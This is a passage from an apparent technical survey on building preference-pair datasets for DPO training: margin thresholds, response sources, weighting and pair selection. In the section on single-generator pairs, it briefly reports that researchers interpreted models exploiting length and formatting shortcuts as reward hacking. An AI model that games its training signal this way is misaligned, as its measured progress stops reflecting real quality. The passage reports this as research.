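The final mixture beat TuluDPO by 2.1 and 2.5 points on two models with 30% fewer pairs, and it also did better on six others. Leaving out the reward filter lowered the score by just over 3 points on each of the first two models. However, filtering by reward alone did worse than using TuluDPO unfiltered. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since Djuhera and colleagues revised their recipe after seeing where the first version fell short on the same benchmarks.

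UltraMix's reward filter requires only that the chosen response score higher than the rejected one, by any margin, and that it be reasonably good. This is further evidence that a good preference dataset can be built without a wide gap in score.

### Thresholds in current use

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) mainly used pairs with a top score above 6 out of 10 and a gap of at least 2. A 7 against a 5 passes, but a 10 against a 9 fails because the gap is too small, and a 6 against a 1 fails because the chosen response isn't good enough. There is no upper limit on the gap, so a 10 against a 1 also passes. With only four samples per prompt, the lowest score is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, which is in the range that worked well for Xiao and colleagues. For safety, *LLM-jp-4* used a five-point scale and required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least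 1.

A fixed threshold tends to remove more prompts as the model gets better. From the same set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model yielded 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model yielded 1,328, 750 and 324 at the same settings. Liu and colleagues don't explain the decline, but a likely reason is that when a model solves a problem four times out of four, its responses have no gap in score. The remaining pairs would then come from problems that are still difficult for it, which may be what a builder wants, but there are far fewer of them.

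Zhou and colleagues filtered pairs by both score gap and similarity. Their judge gave each rewrite four scores from 1 to 5, and they required the average scores of the best and worst rewrites to differ by at least 0.5. They also removed pairs with nearly identical wording, using a cutoff of 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, an expert preferred the trained model's output 84 times. Neither group reports results for other thresholds, so the evidence shows only that these settings can work.

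A threshold set for one judge can't be carried over to another. Two points may be a large gap for a judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8, but a trivial one for a judge that uses the whole scale. To set the threshold, the builder can have a second judge, or the same judge with a reworded prompt, rescore a few hundred pairs, and then find the smallest gap at which the two sets of scores nearly always agree on the winner. Rerunning the same judge with the same prompt and no randomness wouldn't help, because it would give the same scores.

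### A wider margin brings in other differences

Suppose the prompt is "How do I descale a kettle?" and the model has produced four answers.

| Answer | Score | Words | Layout | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 120 | Numbered steps | None |
| B | 7 | 112 | Numbered steps | Leaves out the final rinse |
| C | 4 | 60 | One paragraph | Gives no quantities or times |
| D | 1 | 12 | One joking sentence | Suggests buying a new kettle |

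The pair A over D has a margin of 8, but the model could learn from it to write longer answers, number its steps or stop joking. The pair A over B has a margin of only 2, but the model can learn little from it except that the rinse matters. A over C falls in between. Other differences tend to grow with the margin, because a much worse answer is usually worse in several ways.

LLM-jp-4's procedure would produce no preference pair from this prompt. It would select A as the best answer and D as the worst, then discard the pair because A is ten times as long as D. But a pair with A chosen and B rejected would meet all its thresholds, with a top score of 9, a score gap of 2 and a length ratio of 1.07. Checking all six possible pairs, instead of only the best and worst answers, could recover pairs like this.

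If the builder keeps A as the chosen answer and rejects the most similar answer that meets the minimum margin, the rejected answer is B when the minimum is 2 and C when it is 3. If the judge can't reliably tell a 9 from a 7, C is the better choice, even though it differs from A in more ways. B is similar enough to A that likelihood displacement is worth watching for, although little shared text follows the missing rinse, which comes at the end of the answer.

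## Choosing responses that fit the prompt and the model

After choosing a score margin, a builder still has to decide who writes the responses. A response fits its prompt if it does what the prompt asks, and it fits the model if the model being trained could plausibly have written it. A response can fit one without fitting the other. If a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary, a wordy model may produce four paragraphs, which fit the model but not the prompt. A newspaper editor might answer the same prompt with a terse headline that does what it asks but that the model would almost never write.

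On-policy responses come from the model being trained or, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* defines them, from a recent checkpoint of it. They fit the model almost by definition, but they can't be much better than what it already produces. Off-policy responses, which come from other models or from people, can be better, but the model may assign them very low probability. Similarity to the prompt doesn't measure that probability, so pooling two models' similarity statistics, as MCCE does, can't ensure that Qwen would write the molecules.

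### What an unlikely response does to training

Suppose a pair has two 200-token responses, one written by the model and the other by a different model. The first model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token in its own response and 0.5 to each token in the other.

| | Model's own response | Outside response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 200 × ln 0.9 = −21 | 200 × ln 0.5 = −139 |
| Push on each token's logit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
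| Largest possible rise in log-ratio | 21 | 139 |
| Largest possible implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 2.1 | 13.9 |

These numbers are realistic. In coding experiments by Cai and colleagues, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model assigned an average log-probability of −0.087 per token to its own wrong programs and −0.385 to wrong programs from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. For programs of average length (241 and 467 tokens), the totals are about −21 and −180.

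The gap of 118 in the example doesn't affect the initial loss, because both log-ratios start at 0. But the outside response produces a gradient five times as large on each token, so it can dominate the update.

If the outside response is the rejected one and the two gradients differ in length by the same factor of five, Yuan and colleagues' condition implies that the chosen response loses probability whenever the cosine between the gradients is above 0.2. If the outside response is the chosen one, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make its unusual wording much more likely, because the probability of that wording has much more room to rise. The model then moves far from the reference model as it learns another writer's style.

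Poor fit to the prompt causes a different problem. A chosen response such as "Thank you for your question" would suit almost any prompt. Every pair that chooses it pushes its probability up, and these increases add up because the text is the same each time. The model may then start to use the response for other prompts. Pairs that favour specific answers push its probability back down, so the two groups of pairs conflict.

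### When a model's own responses are not good enough

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models for two rounds, using either the models' own responses or the ready-made ones in UltraFeedback. A preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B before DPO |
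|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 |
| Outside | None | 27.7 | 20.8 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| Outside | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 |
| Own | Outside | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | about 19 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from outside ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from outside ones. But after one round of training on outside responses, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses as from outside ones. A third model, Phi-2, ended between 4% and 6% whichever data it was trained on, so we can conclude little from its results.

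Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages, in which a model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer and then needs high-quality ones. To identify when the second stage begins, they propose estimating whether the outside responses or the model's own are closer to the text that the preference model favours. A simpler explanation also fits these results. With a win rate of 8%, Zephyr rarely wrote a good answer, so even the best of its samples was a poor example, while Llama's developers had already trained it on preferences.

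In Huang and Goyal's comparison, LLaMA-2 did best when trained on its own responses, while the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B improved more on Gemma's. Someone building pairs for a lightly trained model could therefore use responses from other sources in the first round and the model's own after that.

### Letting a stronger model write the first few words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, tried to get some of the quality of a stronger model without losing much fit. They measure fit with a consistency weight, which they took from an earlier method called WPO:

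w(x, y) = exp(average over tokens of log [π(yₜ) / Σ π(v)²])

Here π(yₜ) is the model's probability for the token that comes next, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. Dividing by it adjusts for places where many continuations are reasonable. If the model gives two tokens 0.5 each, the sum is 0.5 and either token scores 1. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82, so the likely token scores 1.10 and the unlikely one 0.12. On-policy responses usually have a weight above 0.9 and off-policy ones below 0.6.

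The method has three steps:

1. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of a response.
2. The model being trained continues from there to the end, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8, which keeps the continuation closer to its most likely wording.
3. The builder collects five such responses per prompt, scores them with ArmoRM and pairs the best with the worst.

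The first few words of a response often determine what kind of answer follows. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and its final score, although responses shorter than that inflate the figure. In one of their examples, the model declined to answer a prompt that asked for a specific event. Given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and scored higher. However, forcing an opening like this could lead a model to invent an experience.

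| Model trained | Who wrote the responses | Average score | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Itself | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen's opening, then itself | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Itself | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
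| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen's opening, then itself | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

For Gemma, the borrowed opening brought most of Qwen's advantage in score with almost no loss of consistency. The win rate rose more with prompts from two other datasets, by 5.0 and 7.3 points. Using whole responses from an outside model can be risky. When Athene-70B, another strong model, replaced Qwen, training on its full responses gave a win rate of only 57.2%, compared with 70.1% when borrowing only its openings.

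Part of the improvement may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their own method, but used published settings for the on-policy runs. The two methods also sampled at different temperatures. When both used 0.8, the new method's lead on AlpacaEval with Gemma shrank from 3.5 points to 2.2, which isn't much more than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.6.

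Gemma also rewrote Qwen's answers in its own style. The rewrites scored as high as Qwen's originals, but their consistency weight was only 0.68, and training on them worked no better than training on Gemma's own responses. With WPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by its consistency weight, the rewrites raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 75.7%, the highest in the study. So builders who can't make outside responses fit the model better may still be able to use them by giving the worst-fitting pairs less weight.

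Whole responses from Qwen worked better than the model's own responses in one case, a Mistral model with little training after its fine-tuning. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for Zephyr.

### Refusals in someone else's words

Safety training often pairs a harmful request with a refusal, which can come from a person or from the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared the two sources while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The chosen response was either a human-written refusal from a curated collection or one the fine-tuned model generated when it was prompted to refuse through a system prompt. The rejected response was always the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer.

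The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their tokens low probabilities on average. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. When trained on its own refusals, the model learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so Li and colleagues used those to train the released model. They don't give refusal rates or benchmark scores for the comparison.

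Their example suggests that perplexity may not be the only factor. For a prompt asking how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal says only that it can't answer "this question for now" and invites another one, while the model's refusal mentions computer viruses. The human-written text would work equally well as a reply to a request for a cake recipe, so it fits both the prompt and the model poorly. A fairer test would compare refusals that are equally specific, or have people write a separate refusal for each request.

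### Giving less weight to pairs that drift from the prompt

*Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with fit to the prompt. It studies language models that rewrite prompts for an image generator. Given "a fox in the snow", the model might add details of style and lighting to get a better picture. The rewritten prompt can get a higher preference score even if it no longer mentions the fox.

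Sem-DPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

W(x, y⁺) = exp(−α × d(x, y⁺))

where d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the user's prompt and the chosen rewrite, and α (alpha) sets how strict the weighting is. With α = 8, the value in the main experiments, a distance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.45, a distance of 0.3 gives 0.09 and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.02. The builder computes the weights once, before training. (The loss as printed omits the logarithm from the rejected response's ratio, but the analysis later in the paper has it.)

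Mohamed and colleagues generated rewrites for 50,000 prompts with a fine-tuned model, turned them into images with Stable Diffusion and used an image preference model to label the better and worse ones. They tested on 200 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows how well the images matched the user's original words, as measured by CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. Qwen-1.5B generated the prompts in every column except the first.

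| Dataset | User's own prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Sem-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.237 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.273 |

Sem-DPO also scored highest on two models of human preference. It improved on DPO's CLIP score by 2–7% in these tests, less than the 8–12% reported in the paper's abstract. It beat DPO on 53.5% of prompts by CLIP score and on 67.3% by one of the preference scores.

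Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause the drift in meaning that Mohamed and colleagues blame on DPO. In the table, the match with the user's words fell furthest with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO's scores are closer to those of the original prompts on all three datasets. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it only applies the triangle inequality to the user's prompt, the rewrite and the image, and doesn't limit how far a trained model's rewrites will drift.

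The weighting should also work for tasks where a good response means nearly the same as its prompt, such as paraphrasing, translation or correcting grammar. It makes little sense for questions, because it would mostly favour responses that repeat the prompt, as with MCCE's matching. A builder could instead have a judge assess whether each response follows the prompt, and weight or drop pairs accordingly.

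Even for rewriting, the embedding model's mistakes carry over into the training data, and too strict a setting discards useful pairs. CLIP scores were highest with α = 4 and fell when α was 10 or more. The weight also does not depend on the rejected response, so a pair can have full influence even if its rejected response is unrelated to the prompt.

### Can two weak models improve a stronger one?

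In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it could write itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the better response would make the model worse, but DPO can still move it in the direction from the worse response to the better one.

An experiment with bold section headings demonstrated this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response, and fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, DPO with the labels swapped cut it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each response left it at 6.1. The result supports the hypothesis but also shows a danger. The pairs that favoured more headings set no limit, and the model ended up making almost every word a heading.

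The effect also appears with real answer quality. In their talk *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe a model that solved 76.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Fine-tuning it on a weaker model's answers cut this to 46.4%, while preference training on weak answers instead raised it to 81.5%.

In their largest test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. The original data used responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of judging by GPT-4o. The new data used no judge and always labelled a response from Qwen2.5-3B as chosen and one from Qwen2.5-1.5B as rejected. The model trained on it matched the original's average score over 11 benchmarks. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the compute used for the original ones.

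Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response has to be roughly as good as the model's own, and that beyond this point the size of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more. This seems to contradict the finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The two groups started from the same fine-tuned model but used different tests. Much of the evidence for chosen quality comes from AlpacaEval, where imitating a stronger model's style probably helps more than it does on mathematics or factual questions.

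### When the label gives away who wrote the response

If the chosen response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another, the model in training can reduce the loss by learning to tell the two models' outputs apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examined how serious this problem is.

They define a spurious feature as a property of a response that the trained model should be indifferent to, such as bullet points or a certain length. A feature is harmless if knowing which response has it gives no clue to which one is chosen. Suppose the chosen responses' generator uses the feature in a share p⁺ of its responses and the rejected responses' generator in a share p⁻. Guessing the label from this feature alone is then right with probability

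accuracy = ½ + ½ |p⁺ − p⁻|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a guess at which model wrote a response, based only on whether it has bullet points, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. An overall average can also hide differences between the models. If the chosen model uses bullet points 60 percentage points more often in mathematics and 60 points less often in coding, the average difference over an equal mix is zero, but the guess is right 80% of the time within each subject.

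Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B and regenerated the responses with pairs of models from the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. When they paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six models they trained got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or improved far less than with the original data. Several other pairs of generators did only slightly better. For OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the datasets that each came from one pair of generators lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

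The responses were easy to tell apart. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but a simple classifier using only formatting could still tell the two models' responses apart on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 83% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). For another pair of generators, the AUROC was 100%.

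During training, models ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, yet their benchmark scores were lower. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the models exploited the shortcuts. Some of the accuracy gap could also arise because a 4-billion-parameter model's answers are much better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, which makes the pairs easier to rank even without shortcuts.

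The original data differs from the single-pair data in having a judge as well as more generators. To test diversity separately, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into high, middle and low tiers by their benchmark results. For each prompt they drew two models from different tiers and always preferred the higher-tier model's response. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but it didn't rise for Mistral-7B. All four remained well behind the models trained on judged data, so having more generators closes only part of the gap.

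One reason may be that the high-tier model's responses are always chosen and the low-tier model's are always rejected, so only the middle tier appears on both sides. Suppose some feature appears in 70% of high-tier responses, 50% of middle-tier responses and 30% of low-tier responses. If every pair matches a high-tier response with a low-tier one, guessing the chosen response from this feature alone is right 70% of the time. With an equal mix of the three pairings, it is still right 63% of the time.

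These results limit Geng and colleagues' recipe but don't refute it, because the two groups used different prompts, trained mostly different models and used different pairs of generators. A builder who wants to do without a judge should at least train a small classifier on length and formatting before trusting the pairs.

### Smaller models as a source of wrong answers

Cai and colleagues also used different models to write the chosen and rejected responses, but they got good results. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to coding problems. Then they ran DPO with correct GPT-4o programs as chosen responses and incorrect programs as rejected ones, varying only the source of the rejected programs. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model. The success rate is the share of sampled programs that passed their tests.

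| Source of rejected programs | Average log-probability per token | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 60.2 |
| No rejected programs, more fine-tuning | – | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.385 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.268 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.292 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.221 | 61.6 |
| The 14B model before fine-tuning | −0.226 | 59.6 |
| The 14B model after fine-tuning | −0.087 | 58.2 |

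Training the 14B model against its own mistakes made it worse than no DPO. Using rejected programs from any of the smaller models made it better than no DPO, at 4–50% of the estimated cost of generating them with the original 14B model. Smaller sources also beat the model's own mistakes at the other three sizes, though only the 7B model was clearly worse than no DPO after training against its own mistakes. For the 14B model, the difference is smaller with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most likely token. The success rate was 63.3% after training against the fine-tuned model's own mistakes and 63.6–64.4% with smaller sources.

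Further experiments support the link between low probability and better results. The researchers sampled eight wrong programs per prompt from each source and picked one with a high probability under the fine-tuned model, one with a low probability or one at random. All three had to pass the same share of tests and be nearly equal in length. The low-probability programs worked best for every source. With programs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they led to a success rate of 63.1%, against 61.9% for the high-probability ones. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a growing share of the original 14B model's rejected programs with ones from a small Llama model. The success rate rose steadily from 59.7% with none replaced to 63.3% with all replaced.

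This is hard to reconcile with the idea that both responses should be as likely as possible. The model's own mistakes may share most of their content with a correct program, so lowering their probability also lowers that of good code. But a low probability isn't enough on its own. Gibberish is extremely unlikely, and using it as the rejected response added almost nothing to fine-tuning for three of the four model sizes. Even shuffled code worked better. The most useful rejected responses seem to be recognisable attempts at the task that the model would rarely write itself.

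Using fixed writers for the chosen and rejected responses may have done little harm because the model had already learned GPT-4o's style during fine-tuning, so style offered less of a shortcut. Unit tests also confirmed that every chosen program was right and every rejected one wrong. Without such tests, a smaller model's response could be the better one.

### Setting up the sources

For most chat models that can already write decent answers, the safest start is to sample both responses from the current model. Fully online training, which generates and judges new pairs at every step, is too expensive for many builders. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a cheaper compromise, which is to generate a batch of on-policy responses before a DPO run and mix them with existing data.

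If the model's own best answers are poor, the builder can add outside responses and filter them by average log-probability per token or by consistency weight. Filtering by total log-probability would mainly remove long responses. The filter matters more for chosen responses, since Cai and colleagues' results favour rejected responses that are somewhat unlikely. These studies didn't test a particular cutoff. One option is to compute the consistency weight for a few hundred of the model's own responses, then drop outside chosen responses whose weights fall far below the range of those values, unless a person or an exact checker confirms that they are much better.

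Each outside source should also supply both chosen and rejected responses. If one model uses a feature 40 percentage points more often than another and always supplies the chosen response, the feature predicts the label 70% of the time. If a judge who doesn't care about the feature picks that model's response in 70% of pairs, the figure falls to 58%, and with an even split it falls to 50%. To get an even split, the builder can find prompts on which the usual loser wins or drop some of the pairs that the usual winner won, but shouldn't swap correct labels.

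Pairs also become outdated as the model changes. A mistake that was common before training may have disappeared halfway through, and new ones may have taken its place. In *DreamBoothDPO*, Ayupov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) studied this with image generators that learn to draw one particular subject, such as someone's dog, in new settings. After each round of DPO, they generated new images, scored them and built new pairs. Two or three rounds worked better than one, and with 1,000 prompts, a second round closed most of the gap to a single round with 4,000. With five or ten rounds, the images followed the text even more closely but looked less like the subject.

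Language models can benefit from new pairs too. Llama rose from 34.0% to 44.5% in its second round of training on its own responses, though its answers also grew by almost a quarter, from an average of 2,014 characters to 2,473. Anyone who refreshes the pairs should therefore keep a fixed set of test prompts and stop when something the scorer doesn't measure starts to get worse.

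## Choosing how many pairs to use, and which

A builder can usually make far more pairs than training needs. Data efficiency is the performance a model reaches per training pair, per label or per unit of compute, and a method can improve one of these while making another worse. If a judge labels 10,000 pairs and the builder trains on the best 1,000, the model may do very well per training pair, but the builder still needed 10,000 labels. Finding the best 1,000 can also take more compute than training on all 10,000.

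### One pair per prompt, or several?

A prompt with n scored responses has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The builder can use one of them (usually best against worst), pair the best response with each of the others, or use them all. With five responses, these options give 1, 4 and 10 pairs. The table shows how many times each response appears as chosen and as rejected.

| Rank of response | Best against worst | Best against all others | All pairs |
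|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| 5 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 4 |

The ten pairs from five ranked responses contain much less than ten times the information of one pair, because DPO margins add up. The margin of the first response over the third, for example, is the margin of the first over the second plus that of the second over the third, so four margins determine all ten. The third response is preferred in two pairs and rejected in two, and these opposing pushes cancel at the start of training.

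A single ranking mistake can also mislabel several pairs. If the judge ranks the third-best response first, two of the four best-against-others pairs have the wrong label, as do two of the ten pairs in the full set. The single best-versus-worst pair is still labelled correctly, although its chosen response is weaker than it should be.

Scoring five responses individually gives labels for all ten pairs, but a judge who compares responses two at a time has to make ten comparisons. When labels are the main expense, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) suggests generating a larger pool of responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. For example, the same ten comparisons could be used on ten of the 190 possible pairs from 20 responses.

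The pipeline in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* normally takes one pair from each prompt, but allows up to two rejected responses when several tie for the lowest score. Xiao and colleagues tested 21 pairings, each as a separate dataset with one pair per prompt, so their results show which pairing works best but not whether using several pairs per prompt would work better.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a small test comparing one preference pair per prompt with five, using a model trained to write sonnets. The researchers measured chrF, the overlap in short character sequences between the model's text and the real poem. With one pair for each of 65 prompts, DPO raised the score from 41.46 to 41.74. With five pairs per prompt, training was unstable and no checkpoint beat the model before DPO. The researchers attribute this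 to repeated exposure to the same few prompts. However, five times as many pairs also means five times as many updates per epoch, so a lower learning rate might have helped. The 0.28 gain from one pair per prompt is also tiny.

### Fewer prompts, with more pairs for some of them

In *BPO*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024) argue that preference datasets have too many prompts and too few responses to each. They group similar prompts by their embeddings and keep the 10% of each group closest to its centre. A fine-tuned model then writes new responses to these prompts, and GPT-4 scores the responses to make many pairs per prompt.

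The last step is to choose which new pairs to keep. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient each pair would produce, compress it to a shorter list of numbers and group pairs with similar gradients. They keep the pairs nearest the centre of each group, which they expect to be the most informative. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval for two models and two datasets, SafeRLHF and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues (HH).

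| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B, SafeRLHF | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-2-13B, SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 36.84 | 18.14 | 48.07 | 21.50 |
| A tenth of the prompts, original pairs | 45.75 | 20.12 | 46.71 | 22.85 |
| The same prompts, many new pairs | 46.18 | 25.34 | 50.30 | 24.68 |
| A random tenth of the new pairs | 43.48 | 23.75 | 48.64 | 21.11 |
| A tenth selected by gradient | 48.24 | 40.25 | 54.27 | 26.96 |

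The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both subsets come from the same pool and are almost the same size. Selection by gradient did better all four times, by 4.8 to 16.5 points. Comparisons with the original dataset are less informative, because only the new responses came from the model being trained.

The case for many pairs per prompt is weaker. Using six to twelve times as many pairs for the same prompts added only 0.4 to 5.2 points, and the new responses may account for some of that. The best subset had 0.6 to 1.2 pairs per retained prompt. This method is also efficient only in the number of pairs it trains on, because Wang and colleagues had to generate, score and compute gradients for pools of about 27,000 to 46,000 pairs before discarding nine-tenths of them.

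### Measuring a pair's influence

A more direct approach is to estimate what training on a pair would do to the loss on a separate validation set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the first-order approximation for one small training step:

change in validation loss ≈ −η × (∇L_validation · ∇L_pair)

The inner product in brackets is the pair's influence. It is large and positive when the pair's update points in the same direction as the average update from the validation pairs. (The standard formula also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but that is too expensive for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out.)

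Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with moderate influence were better for training than those with the most influence. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on each group. Only the middle group steadily improved both the loss on 300 test pairs and the average margin. With the high-influence group, the margin kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose. With the low-influence group, the test loss rose.

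Average loss and average margin can rise together if a few margins grow a lot and others shrink. Two test pairs with margins of 0.5 have an average loss of 0.474. If their margins become 4 and −2, the average margin doubles to 1, but the average loss rises to 1.07. Training on the high-influence pairs seems to have greatly increased the margins on some comparisons at the expense of others.

Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one GPU with the larger model, so Zhang and colleagues use two faster measures. One is the pair's DPO margin. The other is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They keep pairs with mid-range values of both. Scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes.

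They tested the rule on five larger or older models. The table shows how often each model's AlpacaEval answers after DPO beat its answers from before DPO, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Share of pairs kept | All pairs | Random subset | Reward-model filter | Middling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
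| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Average | | 69.8 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 79.2 |

Selecting middling pairs worked best for every model. Randomly dropping 36–48% of the pairs didn't reduce performance on average, so a selection method that keeps half the pairs needs to beat a random half, not just match the full dataset. Selecting middling pairs beat a random half by 9.5 points, although an ordinary reward-model filter achieved more than half of that gain.

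The method saves neither labels nor compute. Every pair needs a label, because computing its margin requires knowing which response is better. The procedure also trains for one epoch on all the pairs, trains the copy on a validation set a quarter as large, and then retrains for two epochs on the selected pairs. With 64% of the pairs kept, the total is equivalent to about 2.5 epochs on the full set, compared with 2 for using all the pairs without selection.

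Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model. The models' selections differed, but agreed more within the Pythia family than between families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points but didn't improve Qwen's. Some dependence is expected, because a model that has already learned a comparison gains little from seeing it again. Testing the stronger claim, that a pair can help one model and harm another, would require training each model on the pairs selected for the other. Until that is done, a builder should be wary of reusing a subset selected for a different model.

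Margin-based rules also differ in which margins they select. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps in implicit reward, because these are the hardest. Zhang and colleagues would discard many of the same pairs as ambiguous or mislabelled. The right choice probably depends on how reliable the labels are.

### Selecting pairs whose updates raise the score

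Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask which pair's update would do most to raise the average quality of the model's responses. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the quality scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and g⁺ and g⁻ the gradients of their log-probabilities. At the start of training, two sampled responses suggest moving the parameters in the direction q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻ to raise average quality. A DPO step moves them in the direction βσ(−m)(g⁺ − g⁻). The inner product of the two directions estimates how much the DPO step helps. If the gradients are at right angles and both have squared length C, it simplifies to

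gain ≈ C × β × σ(−m) × (q⁺ − q⁻)

The rule is to multiply each possible pair's score margin by its DPO weight and take the pair with the largest product. Suppose candidates A, B and C score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model wrongly prefers B to A.

| Pair | Score margin | DPO margin | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.036 |
| A over B | 0.1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.073 |
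| B over C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.009 |

Best-versus-worst pairing would select the pair A over C, which the model already ranks correctly, while the new rule selects A over B. Before training, all pairs have the same weight, so the two rules make the same choice.

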